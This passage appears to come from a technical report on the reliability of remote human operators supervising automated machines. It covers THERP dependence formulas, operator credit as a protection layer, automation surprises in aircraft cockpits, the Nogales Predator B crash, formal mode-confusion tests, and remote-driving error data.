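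The beta-factor fits an operator and an automatic stop badly because they are not alike. A more natural measure is the probability that the operator fails when the stop has failed. The crane needs the operator only then, and if the stop usually fails because of a bad picture, that is also when the operator's screen is most likely to be misleading.

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem when one worker checked another's work. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) sets out five levels of dependence between two human tasks, using a method called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Each level has a formula for the chance of failing the second task after failing the first, based on p, the chance of failing the second task on its own. The table applies the formulas to the crane's operator, for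 whom p is 0.1. This extends the method, since a machine performs one of the two tasks here.

| Dependence | Formula | Operator's failure probability | Accidents a year | About once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0000145 | 69,000 years |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.229 | 0.0000229 | 44,000 years |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.55 | 0.000055 | 18,000 years |
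| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |

If the operator sees the same misleading picture as the automation, high dependence is a reasonable first assumption. Under that assumption, the operator's failure probability rises from 0.1 to 0.55 and accidents become 5.5 times as frequent. The operator then makes the crane only 1.8 times safer than it would be with no operator.

Even assuming high dependence may overestimate the protection an operator adds. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a firm that prepares a customer's tax return. If the customer supplies expense records that are wrong but believable, the firm cannot detect the error, and dependence is complete. If the customer and the firm each work out the return separately, dependence between their arithmetic errors is zero. An operator who has only the misleading picture is in the same position as the firm with the false records.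 High dependence is a better assumption for an operator who has another clue, such as a second camera or the sound of the motor, or who can interpret the picture better than the software can.

Dependence on the initiating event can matter even more. The table assumes that whatever sends the crane too far has no effect on the automatic stop. Suppose that in 1 of every 10 such events, the software goes wrong because of a misleading picture that the stop also uses. In those events, the stop is certain to fail, and they alone cause 0.1 × 1 × 0.55 × 0.01 = 0.00055 accidents a year, which is 55 times the original estimate for all causes.

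### How far to trust the dependence formulas

The formulas are more precise than the evidence behind them. Swain and Guttmann set the intermediate levels so that the chance of a second failure would lie about 5%, 15% or 50% of the way from its value under independence to certainty. They chose these values to give believable results for typical tasks in nuclear plants, and called them interim. They rejected a logarithmic scale because it made joint failures look so rare that analysts would underestimate human error.

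Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades, although the values in them have no documented technical basis. They estimated dependence from the errors students made while starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%, where 0% means an error in one action doesn't change the chance of an error in the other and 100% means it makes the other error certain.

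These estimates are probably too high. Each is based on 12 to 16 trials, and students failed both actions in only one or two of them. Yang and Park also assumed that a student unaffected by earlier errors would fail an action once in 1,000 attempts, but students failed the first action of each pair in 6% to 33% of trials. Because the assumed rate is so low, the calculation counts nearly every repeated failure as dependence, even when a student simply found both actions hard. A wider analysis in the same study found less dependence between actions in different areas of the screen, which is consistent with the idea that a separate source of information helps.

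For a remotely operated machine, the formulas are most useful as a stress test. If a design meets its safety target only in the first row of the table, its developers need evidence that the operator and the automation fail independently.

### When an operator's response earns credit

Process engineers have long debated whether to count a person as a layer of protection. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, argues for doing so because a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. Engineers usually assume a probability of failure of 0.1, which credits the person with reducing risk by a factor of 10. Company practice ranges from no credit to a factor of 100, according to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013). *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*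 attributes such disagreement to the unreliability of human behaviour.

In the UK, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats an alarm with an operator's response as a low-integrity function if the company claims that it reduces risk by a factor of up to 10. If the company claims more, the whole function becomes a safety instrumented system and a more demanding standard applies. HSE defines the function as the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment that carries out the operator's action, so the claimed risk reduction applies to all four together.

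Under this definition, a remote operator can meet the usual standard, a failure probability of no more than 0.1, while the whole chain misses it. Suppose the operator responds correctly 90% of the time, the data link works 98% of the time and the sensor works 99% of the time. The chain then succeeds in 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 87%, of cases, so its failure probability is about 0.13. The operator's 90% is not guaranteed either. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot (2022) asks whether companies that claim credit for operator response do enough to ensure that it is reliable.

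### Remote operation against the same conditions

The guidance sets five main conditions for counting the operator as a layer of protection: an alarm the operator can detect, enough time to respond, a clear action to take, independence from the other layers, and practice. Remote operators meet some of these conditions in some jobs, but seldom all of them.

exida's criteria for the usual credit include ample indications of danger and an operator who is always monitoring the process. For a remote assistant, the alarm is the car's request for help. Suppose the automation requests help in 80% of the cases where it is about to act dangerously, and the operator answers correctly in 90% of those. The operator then prevents 72% of the dangerous actions, so the probability of failure is 0.28. Even an operator who always answered correctly could reduce it only to 0.2, because the automation doesn't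 request help in the other 20% of cases.

**The operator needs enough time.** Bridges advises that the operator should need no more than half the time between the first sign of trouble and the point of no return. The time allowed should also exceed 5 minutes for a response from the control room, or 10 minutes if someone must go into the plant. exida asks for more than 20 minutes. The car approaching an obstacle in the earlier example had 4.5 seconds before it needed to brake. Under Bridges's rule, its operator would have half of that, minus the delay in the link, which is under 2 seconds.

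Slower machines can give the operator more time to respond. If two ships 8 nautical miles apart approach head-on at 12 knots each, they will meet in 20 minutes. An operator ashore who can respond within 10 minutes would satisfy Bridges' rule, though not exida's, provided the ship can still turn away at that point. A driverless car that has stopped in a safe place may also be able to wait several minutes for an answer. The thresholds come from plants where operators must diagnose a fault from many instruments, so a remote operator may well manage a simple task faster. But a company that relies on a response within seconds cannot use the 0.1 figure and needs its own measurements.

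The operator needs a clear action to take. Bridges recommends a short guide for each alarm, covering what to do immediately, how to tell whether the alarm is real, and how to find and fix the cause. Some plants let the operator open the guide on the control screen with one click. Even to approve a car's proposed route, the operator needs to know which of the car's own checks the approval suspends. Operators of some machines need a guide even for "stop," which for a fixed-wing drone might mean circling or flying to a landing site.

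**Independence.** Under Bridges' criteria, no single failure may disable two layers counted separately. A remote operator who relies on the automation's cameras, and whose stop command travels over the same link as the video, is not an independent layer against a camera fault or a lost connection. The operator may be independent against a planning error if the cameras are working and the picture plainly shows the danger.

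Bridges also rules out relying on an operator to correct their own mistake, because the tiredness, distraction or poor instructions that caused it may still be present. In the case of the Waymo car and the school bus, the remote assistant's error helped start the sequence, so an analyst could not also count that assistant as the layer that would stop it. Similarly, errors by a remote driver or a surgeon at a console often belong at the start of the calculation, as initiating events.

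Bridges calls for enough practice to bring the chance of failing to act in time below 0.1, and suggests that this may take one drill per operator per alarm each year. The site should keep the results as evidence. If a team passes 29 realistic drills in a row, it can be about 95% confident that its failure probability is below 0.1, since a team that failed 1 time in 10 would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 29. Repeating this for each of the 105 intervention scenarios that researchers collected in Birmingham would take 3,045 drills. Simulators make that many drills feasible, but operators who know they are in a drill may be more alert than during an ordinary shift.

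### What human reliability research says about remote operators

Human reliability analysis, the field that produced THERP, has begun to study remote operators, but it does not yet offer a failure probability for them. In *Human-Autonomy Teams*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) examine operators who supervise fleets of driverless passenger vehicles and act as a safety barrier in emergencies. They treat the operator and the automation as a team and ask what would make either perform worse.

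Correa-Jullian and colleagues adapt performance shaping factors, which are conditions that raise or lower the chance of error. For the operator, these include training, fatigue, the quality of procedures, the number of vehicles per person, and delay in the link. The researchers then look for counterparts in the automation. For example, attention corresponds to how the vehicle divides its computing power among tasks, and experience corresponds partly to the range of conditions in the vehicle's data and tests. Some of the analogies are loose, but they encourage analysts to examine the operator and the automation in similar detail.

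The list of factors also helps identify dependence between the human and the automation, although the paper does not use it to calculate that dependence. Operator fatigue affects only the human layer. Bad weather can impair both the automation's perception and the operator's view, and heavy traffic can make the task harder for both. An analyst could therefore mark the factors that affect both layers and use a higher level of dependence when those conditions are present.

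Correa-Jullian and colleagues question one of the main arguments for treating remote assistance as low-risk, which is that companies generally intend operators to help in situations that are not critical to safety. They write that in real traffic there may be no clear line between critical and non-critical situations, or not enough time to judge the risk. They also say validation remains a problem because few projects have collected data on remote supervision. They want companies to use records of response times, operators' errors and the automation's performance to improve training and interfaces. Analysts could also use these records to replace the borrowed 0.1 with a measured value.

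### Knowing which layers are working

Operators who do not know which layers are degraded or shared cannot judge how much safety depends on their own actions. Suppose maintenance staff disconnect the crane's mechanical limit for a day without telling the control room. While it is disconnected, the accident rate is 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year, 100 times the original figure, even if the operator and the automatic stop are independent. If they share a misleading picture, the rate is 0.0055 a year. The operator's screen shows no change, but an operator who knew about the disconnection could slow the crane, keep people off the platform or refuse to run it until the limit was back.

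Training alone cannot supply this knowledge, because it changes from day to day. Correa-Jullian and colleagues cite research that attributes accidents in operator teams more to poor communication and coordination than to a lack of technical knowledge. That is a reason not to rely on more lectures about how the machine works. The operator needs to know that the limit is a separate layer, and someone must also tell the operator when it is out of service. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* warns that communication often suffers when companies move control to a central room.

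The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England shows how a shared layer can mislead people. In December 2005 a tank overflowed and the fuel vapour exploded. The tank's level gauge had stuck, so control-room operators saw a steady level and the alarms that relied on the gauge did not sound. A separate high-level switch, meant to shut off the flow, also failed. The industry's later guidance, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, recommends defining what control-room operators are responsible for, including in automated systems, and giving them interfaces that let them reliably detect and diagnose problems.

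Such an interface would show a remote operator which safeguards are available and which share a sensor, link or power supply. An operator who knows that the video and the automatic stop depend on the same camera will not take the absence of an alarm as confirmation that the picture is right, and can ask for another view before sending the next command. The operator does not need β or the THERP formulas to do this.

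## Automation surprises and how much of the system an operator must know

An operator can know that every safeguard is in service and still misjudge what the machine will do next. Most automation has several modes, or settings that determine how it responds to commands and events, and it can change mode without a command. An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. It is called mode confusion if it happens because the operator is wrong about which mode the machine is in. Much of the research on both comes from airline cockpits, where pilots were already supervising computers in the 1980s.

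### What pilots asked about their aircraft

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors. Among those with more than a year's experience on the 757, about 55% agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Wiener summed up the questions he heard most often as "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

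Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, wanted to know the reasons for those answers. They asked Boeing 737 pilots to describe particular surprises with the flight management system, a computer that flies the aircraft according to the route, heights and speeds the pilots have entered (Sarter and Woods, 1993, in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*). They sent the questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Pilots who had had trouble may have been more likely to reply, so the replies are better evidence of which surprises occur than of how often they occur.

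Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. For example, a pilot could select a rate of climb that pushed the airspeed outside its permitted range. The automation would then switch modes on its own to protect the aircraft, and the rate of climb could change sharply. Another 54 reports concerned entries that the computer rejected. The airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for the same instruction, and the message "Invalid Entry" did not show which format was right. Remote operators could have the same problem if a company updates its vehicles a few at a time.

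An indirect mode change occurs when a command has a side effect on the mode because of the machine's current state. Sarter and Woods describe how one contributed to a 1990 airliner crash at Bangalore, India. The aircraft had a mode called "open descent", in which the engines went to idle and the automation kept up speed by lowering the nose, regardless of any height limits in the flight plan. Pilots could enter it by pulling either of two knobs in the right circumstances. They could also enter it by selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected one. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise how close the aircraft was to that altitude, and so had no reason to check for a mode change. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

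Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the operator's mental model has gaps, and the display gives weak feedback about what the automation is doing and will do. They also found that crews generally noticed a surprise from the movement of the aircraft, such as flying past the point where it should have begun to descend, and seldom from the displays. A remote operator cannot feel a vehicle accelerate or hear its motor change pitch unless the link carries that information, so they may notice a surprise even later than an onboard crew would.

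### Gaps that routine work does not reveal

Sarter and Woods then tested 20 airline pilots on a simulated hour-long flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen already flew the Boeing 737 model in question and averaged about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine tasks, such as changing the route. Unusual situations gave very different results:

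| Situation | What the pilot had to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a take-off at 40 knots | Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle will push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it | 16 pilots left out the disconnection; one of the other four did not know why it mattered |
| Leaving the automatic approach mode to avoid other traffic | There were three ways to do it, and several plausible actions that would not work | Three pilots knew all three ways and seven knew none; another seven mixed a way that worked with one that did not |
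| Losing the radio signal that guides the descent | The guidance marks disappear from the display | Some pilots took several minutes to notice, and about half did not know the consequences |

The pilots described how they would abandon the take-off but did not carry it out. Two argued that they could have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the levers to move would be ready to hold them back. Three others could describe the throttle's modes correctly afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it, a problem that psychologists call inert knowledge.

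The percentages apply to one aircraft and a small group of pilots more than 30 years ago, but the gap between routine skill and handling rare events matters for any company that judges its operators by their everyday work. A pilot could fly for years without abandoning a take-off at 40 knots, and the pilots' skill at routine tasks did not reveal that they would get it wrong. Sarter and Woods saw how this could happen when they watched ten crews in training. The crews quickly learned recipes for standard tasks, but even in the last sessions many could not explain how the parts of the system worked together.

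### The Nogales crash

On 25 April 2006 a Predator B, a drone with a 66-foot wingspan, crashed at night near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. An employee of the drone's manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it from a ground station at an army airfield to patrol the border for US Customs and Border Protection. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Its *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes the sequence of events, and its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, examines the design of the controls.

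The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. Normally the pilot flew the drone from the first, and a Border Patrol agent operated its camera from the second. Each console had a condition lever, and what the lever did depended on the console's mode:

| Lever position | When the console is flying the drone | When the console is operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
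| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. That position was a harmless camera setting, but it would stop the engine if the second console took over the flying. The checklist therefore required the pilot to match the levers on the two consoles before switching.

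The station's log listed 16 console lockups since the previous December. The crew had to delay this flight because the first console could not establish a link. A technician fixed this by swapping the main processor cards between the two consoles. The NTSB criticised the swap because it might only have moved the fault to the backup console.

During the accident pilot's second turn at the controls, a screen on the first console went blank and came back with frozen data. He asked the agent to leave the second console, checked two of its settings, and switched control to it at 03:32:57. He did not use the checklist, and later told investigators he had been in a hurry. The second console's lever was still in the middle, so switching control shut off the fuel.

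A warning of engine failure appeared four seconds later on a lower screen, among other warnings that the system did not rank by urgency. The main display showed no engine data because camera operators did not need it. The pilot knew that the drone was not holding its altitude but not why, and he wrongly concluded that the second console had also locked up. The NTSB judged that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

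Instead, the crew deliberately cut the radio link. A drone that lost its link was supposed to climb and follow a stored route automatically until someone regained contact, and the technician planned to recover it from a mobile ground station. The last recorded data from the drone came at 03:35:03, about two minutes after the switch. Without engine power it could not climb, and it glided down until the terrain permanently blocked its radio link.

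At least eight safeguards might have prevented the crash or made it less likely:

| Safeguard | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| Checklist for switching consoles | The pilot did not use it |
| Technician acting as co-pilot for the checklist | The technician was present but did not take on that role |
| Instructor in the room, a condition of the pilot's approval to fly | The instructor was in another building and arrived after the crew had cut the link |
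| Warning tone | Every fault had the same tone, and the technician thought it meant that the satellite link had failed |
| Automatic engine restart | It could not work with the lever in the middle, or without the satellite system |
| Satellite control link | The drone switched it off to save its battery after the engine stopped |
| Stored route for a lost link | The drone needed engine power to climb and stay on it |
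| Mobile ground station | The drone was already too low for a radio link |

An analyst who counted these as independent layers would have greatly overestimated the protection. The engine failure alone made the stored route useless and disabled the satellite link, which was one of the conditions for an automatic restart. The crew then misdiagnosed the problem, so they gave up the working link through which they could have restarted the engine.

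The NTSB named the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable cause, with the unresolved lockups, poor maintenance and weak supervision by the border agency as contributing factors. It also found that giving one lever two functions could cause an unsafe condition. In 2004, the engine of a similar drone flown by the US Coast Guard had stopped after its crew switched operating positions, but that crew restarted it. The fact that two crews made nearly the same error is good evidence that the design made the error more likely.

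The accident pilot's experience and training made the error more likely. He had flown the older Predator A for 519 hours and the Predator B for only 27. The Predator A's console had no condition lever to match. His training records showed no specific instruction in switching control between consoles, and he had not completed the exercise on handing over control in flight. The NTSB also found that other pilots did not know the route a drone would first take after losing its link. On the accident flight, another pilot had set the first part of that route at 9,000 feet, although air traffic controllers expected the drone at 15,000.

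### Degani and Heymann's test

An analyst could have shown the Nogales error before it happened, as a mismatch between a diagram of the machine and a diagram of what the pilot believed about it. In 2002 Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel published a formal test that searches for such mismatches. STPA also treats an operator's wrong model of the system as a cause of unsafe commands, but the analyst has to think of each wrong belief.

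The test represents both the machine and the operator's model as state machines. A state machine is a list of states, with the events that lead from each one to another. A lamp with a push switch, for example, has two states, on and off, and one event, the push. To run the test, the analyst needs four things:

1. A state machine for the automation, including the changes it makes without a command.
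2. A division of its states into classes that the operator must tell apart to do the task safely, such as "may move" and "will stay still".
3. A state machine for the operator's model, which the analyst usually derives from the manual and training material.
4. A list of the events that the operator can see or trigger.

The analyst starts both state machines in matching states and runs them together. Both change state when an event occurs that the operator can see or trigger, but only the machine's changes state on other events. The analyst follows every possible event from every pair of states until no new pairs appear, and looks for two main kinds of problem.

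An error state is a pair of states, the machine's state *m* and the state *u* in the operator's model, that belong to different classes. In symbols, *c*(*m*) ≠ *c*(*u*), where *c* gives the class of a state. The operator may think the machine is safe when it is not, or the reverse. An operator who wrongly believes that a parked car might move could keep firefighters away from it for no reason.

In a blocking state, the machine makes a change that the operator's model rules out. The operator sees the change but cannot explain it or predict what will happen next. Degani and Heymann also describe the opposite, an augmenting state, in which the operator expects a change that the machine will not make.

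At Nogales, either console could be in control, and each lever had three positions, giving 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations. To keep the drone in the air, the pilot mainly needed to know which combinations left the fuel on and which turned it off. In his model, switching consoles left the fuel on, but the switch actually turned it off if the second lever was in the middle position. The test would reach an error state the first time it ran through that event.

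If the test finds no problems, the operator's model is adequate for the task, even if it has far fewer states than the machine. The operator needs to know only which class of states the machine is in and which class it will enter after the next event.

Heymann and Degani later developed a procedure for finding the simplest adequate model. In outline, the analyst marks every pair of machine states that belong to different classes. The analyst then marks any other pair from which the same event leads to a marked pair, and repeats this until there are no new marks. The analyst can merge the states in an unmarked pair into one state in the operator's model, because no sequence of events leads from them to states in different classes.

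### A worked example: the car that stops waiting

Suppose a driverless car stops at an obstruction and asks a remote operator whether to go on. Its designers add a 30-second timeout so that unanswered requests do not leave cars standing in the road.

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | The car sends a request | Waiting |
| Waiting | The operator sends "proceed" | Driving |
| Waiting | The operator sends "stay" | Parked |
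| Waiting | 30 seconds pass without an answer | Driving |
| Parked | The operator sends "proceed" | Driving |
| Parked | The operator sends "stay" | Parked |

The task has two classes, "may move" for a car that is driving and "held" for one that is waiting or parked. The training manual covers every row except the timeout, and the screen shows the request as open until somebody answers it.

At the start of the test, the car is driving and the operator believes it is driving. The car sends a request, and both the car's state machine and the operator's model move to "waiting". After thirty seconds the car starts driving, but nothing on the screen changes, so the operator's model stays at "waiting". This is an error state, because the car may move while the operator believes it is held. If a road worker phones the control room to ask whether it is safe to walk in front of the car, the operator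 will say yes.

If the screen did change to "driving" when the timeout expired, the operator would see a change that is impossible in their model, where a waiting car moves only after "proceed". The error state would become a blocking state. This would be an improvement, because the operator would know that something unexpected had happened, but they might need to stop the car while still working out why it had moved.

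One fix is to display the timeout as a countdown and teach operators what happens when it reaches zero. The operator's model then needs all three states. Waiting and parked are both in the "held" class, but a waiting car starts driving after 30 seconds and a parked one does not, so the procedure marks them as different. The operator must also watch the countdown. With Motional's link delays, a "stay" sent when the screen shows less than about 0.4 seconds would arrive too late, so the displayed countdown should end slightly early.

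The other repair is to make the timeout lead to "parked" instead of "driving". From both "waiting" and "parked", "proceed" then leads to "driving", and every other event leaves the car held. The procedure therefore leaves the pair "waiting" and "parked" unmarked, and the operator needs only two states, one in which the car may move and one in which it stays still until someone sends "proceed". An operator who doesn't know about the timeout can still predict everything that matters to the task.

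The simpler model works only if "proceed" has the same effect in both held states. If a parked car also needed a restart command, an operator who sent "proceed" would wrongly expect it to move, and would have to learn the difference between the states after all. The repair may also leave the car blocking the road, and for a fixed-wing drone only the first repair may be possible.

Both approaches were available for the Predator B. The checklist relied on the pilot to know about the second lever and remember it. A proposal made after the crash would prevent switching between consoles if their levers disagreed, though the NTSB had not yet been able to assess the details. With that change, switching would never alter the fuel supply, and the pilot would not need to know that it once could. The console would still have to show which lever was out of place, because a pilot whose first console had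 frozen would face a new surprise if the second did not take over.

### The same action with two results

In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues later applied this kind of modelling to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. In both, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly adjusted the tail surface to push the nose down.

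The aircraft has a protection against unwanted adjustments of this kind. If the autopilot is pushing the nose down and the pilot pulls back on the control column, a switch under the floor stops the motor. But Boeing designed MCAS to act when the pilot was already pulling back, so the aircraft disabled the switch while MCAS was active. Pulling back therefore stopped the autopilot from moving the tail but did not stop MCAS, and a pilot might not know which system was moving it.

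Barshi and colleagues call this apparent non-determinism. The designer can predict the aircraft's behaviour completely, but it looks random to the pilot. The two states respond differently to the same action, so the pilot needs to distinguish them but has no reliable way to do so. The researchers suggest showing the difference with a conspicuous mode indication or an alert, or explaining it in training.

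The accidents give some reason to doubt that explanation is enough. The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed, but the captain countered it 21 times with a thumb switch. He then handed over to the first officer, apparently without mentioning what he had been doing, and the first officer did not compensate enough. The Ethiopian crew had supposedly learned about MCAS and how to disable it, and their aircraft crashed too. Barshi and colleagues also point out that the Lion Air crew's confusion began before MCAS did anything, when a false stall warning started shaking the captain's controls at take-off. A formal model of the tail adjustment would not have shown how hard it is to reason under those conditions.

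The model came after the accidents, when everyone knew which switch to look at. Designers would have had to pick that switch out from many others, which requires a way to search much larger models.

### Searching large models by computer

In model checking, a computer explores every state that a model can reach and tests whether a stated property is always true. For the car, the property could be that the operator never believes the car is held while it may move. If the property fails, the program returns a counterexample, which is the sequence of events that led to the failure. In this case, the counterexample would be that the car sends a request, 30 seconds pass, and the car drives.

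*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews work that applies formal verification to people and automation. They argue that engineers struggle to anticipate failures in these systems because the parts, including the people, interact in unexpected ways. A computer can try combinations that nobody has thought of, if the model contains them. The main obstacle is the number of possible states, which doubles with every yes-or-no variable, so 20 variables give about a million states and 40 give about a trillion.

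Analysts can also model an operator who makes mistakes. A model of the Predator B would show the engine shutdown only if it allowed the pilot to skip a checklist step. Engineers have used this approach on a pump that lets hospital patients control their own pain relief. They found a problem that a mistake in programming the pump could cause, then used the same model to compare solutions.

In *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, Bolton, Zheng and Kang add probabilities to the operator's errors to calculate how likely an accident is, as well as whether a mistake can lead to one. As an illustration, if pilots skipped the lever check in 1 of every 100 switches and failed to restart the engine in half of those cases, they would lose the drone in 1 of every 200 switches. This calculation needs measured error rates, as do the estimates for a human safety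 layer.

### Where the test stops working

To use Degani and Heymann's test, someone must be able to write down what the machine will do after each event. Engineers can usually do this for the logic that switches a car between driving, waiting and parked, but not for an object-recognition network, because nobody can list its errors in advance.

The test is still useful for a car with learned components. The analyst can treat "the network fails to detect a person" as an event that might happen at any time, and check whether the operator would know what mode the car was in afterwards. But the operator cannot predict when the event will occur, and usually cannot see it.

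A model can also pass part of the test by being vague. A model in which the car "may or may not stop for a person" never produces a blocking state, because it rules nothing out. It is correct, but it doesn't help an operator decide whether to send "proceed". A useful model has to predict which class the car will be in.

The test's result also depends on how the designers divide the car's states into classes. In the earlier example of the cardboard box, "proceed" made the car ignore new objects in a patch of road for ten seconds. If the only classes had been "may move" and "held", the test would have passed despite this danger. To detect it, the designers would also have had to distinguish a moving car that will stop for a child from one that will not.

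Even when automation is fully specified, the operator model used in the test may differ from the operator's actual mental model. Barshi and colleagues note that a person's model decays without practice and gets worse under fatigue and stress. The three pilots with inert knowledge in the 737 simulator would have passed any test of what they could explain afterwards.

### Extending the method to learning systems

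Recent work tries to recover enough predictability for formal methods to be useful. One approach surrounds the learned component with formal contracts, which specify what each component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. Software then checks whether the contracts together satisfy the requirements for the whole system. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) applies this approach to an aircraft system that alerts its pilot when a sensor becomes unreliable. The researchers included requirements on the exchange between the system and the pilot, and examined what happens if the pilot does not respond.

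That addition is valuable because a proof that assumes the pilot answers promptly would not cover cases like the unanswered request in the car example. But the proof holds only while every component satisfies its contract, and an engineer still needs other evidence that a learned component will do so in unfamiliar conditions.

Another approach is to derive the state machine from the system's behaviour. In automata learning, a program sends sequences of inputs to a system, records the outputs, and builds a state machine that produces the same outputs. It then looks for further sequences for which the model's outputs differ from the system's, and corrects the model. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) applies model learning to systems in which people and machines share control, with the aim of adjusting how much the automation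 does. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) combines automata learning with statistical methods for software-controlled machines.

A state machine obtained in this way could substitute for a missing specification in Degani and Heymann's test, but it is only as complete as the trials used to build it. If no trial leaves the car's request unanswered for more than 20 seconds, the state machine will have no 30-second timeout. It will then match the operator's mistaken model, and the test will not detect the mistake.

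Designers could also show the operator how confident the learned component is. *GURU* (2026), which describes an AI system for engineering and operating critical equipment, cautions that these estimates become less reliable when conditions differ from those in the training data, which is when an independent check matters most. It also describes runtime assurance, in which a simpler, verified controller takes over whenever the learned one approaches the limits of safe operation. Engineers have applied this to aircraft and spacecraft.

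Runtime assurance suits the formal test well because the verified controller and the rule for switching to it have a specification, even though the learned component does not. An operator could rely on the machine to stay within its safe limits without predicting each decision, as long as the sensors correctly show where those limits are. But when the verified controller takes over, the mode changes without anyone commanding it. The operator needs to see that this has happened and know whether "proceed" still does what it did a moment before.

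## What a remote link hides and what the interface must show

Even a perfect mode display shows only the machine's state. To choose the right command, the operator must also know what is happening around the machine, and a remote operator has less information about that than someone aboard.

### What distance removes

Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, which involves perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Remote operators lack several things that people normally use to build it.

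| Lost cue | What a person aboard learns from it | What a remote operator may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Motion and force | How hard the machine is braking, turning or pulling | Whether a car will stop before the line, or how hard a surgical instrument is pulling on tissue |
| Sound | The direction of a siren, a shout, or a motor that is starting to fail | Whether an ambulance is coming up behind |
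| Peripheral view | Movement to the side, without looking for it | Whether a cyclist has drawn level with the car |
| Depth | Distance and closing speed | Whether a gap is wide enough |
| The recent past | How the scene developed | Whether someone is standing behind a parked van, having walked there before the operator connected |

Missing sounds and side views mainly harm perception. Poor depth and motion cues harm projection, because the operator misjudges when the machine will stop or reach something. An operator who connects late may perceive everything on the screen but misunderstand it because they missed the events that explain it. At sea, crews often switch off the autopilot in rough weather and steer by hand to feel how the ship responds to the waves, but a crew ashore cannot feel that response.

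Designers can replace some of these cues. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) describes the control station that Vay uses for remote driving. Microphones on the car carry street noise to the driver's headphones, motors add resistance to the steering wheel, and the screen shows how hard the car is braking and cornering. *Driving Experience and Behavior Change in Remote Driving* compares three settings of steering resistance and finds that having none made the driving experience significantly worse, both remotely and in a real car. This result is about how the driving felt and does not show that steering resistance prevents crashes.

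### Mistakes during remote driving

Hans and Adamy studied 25 of Vay's remote drivers, who covered 14,292 kilometres on public roads in Las Vegas while gaining experience. A safety driver sat in the car and took over when the remote driver made a mistake. The researchers analysed 183 takeovers, about one every 78 kilometres, and left out those caused by technical faults or other people's driving. All the drives were in daylight and dry weather, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 miles per hour.

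In 38% of the takeovers, the remote driver had failed to respond in time to another road user or an obstacle. The car was leaving its lane in 22%, and the driver braked too late for a sign or signal in 19%. Another 8% involved a traffic light changing to red.

Among drivers with less than 200 kilometres of experience, 93% of the takeovers for late braking happened after the driver had seen the sign or light and called it out. These drivers knew they had to stop but did not brake enough, as one would expect of people who cannot feel the car slow down. A companion paper, *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025), surveyed 19 remote drivers. Eleven described braking as a challenge, compared with three or fewer for accelerating.

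Operators still made mistakes at low speed. Of the failures to respond to other road users, 61% occurred below 6 miles per hour and two-thirds at junctions. The lane departures were also concentrated at low speeds, often in turns. Hans and Adamy suggest that delay, missing physical feedback and distorted spatial perception may be responsible, but they did not test these explanations.

The takeover rate fell steeply over each driver's first 400 kilometres and then levelled off. Practice probably explains much of this pattern, but the sample also changed, because only 16 of the 25 drivers contributed data beyond 500 kilometres.

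The study did not compare remote driving with the same people driving from inside the car, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes were due to driving remotely. The safety drivers may also have stepped in early. In at least 104 cases, the likely result without intervention was a minor traffic violation or a situation in which others would have had to react, but not with an emergency manoeuvre. Only two cases carried a significant chance of damage to the car.

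### How far the machine travels unseen

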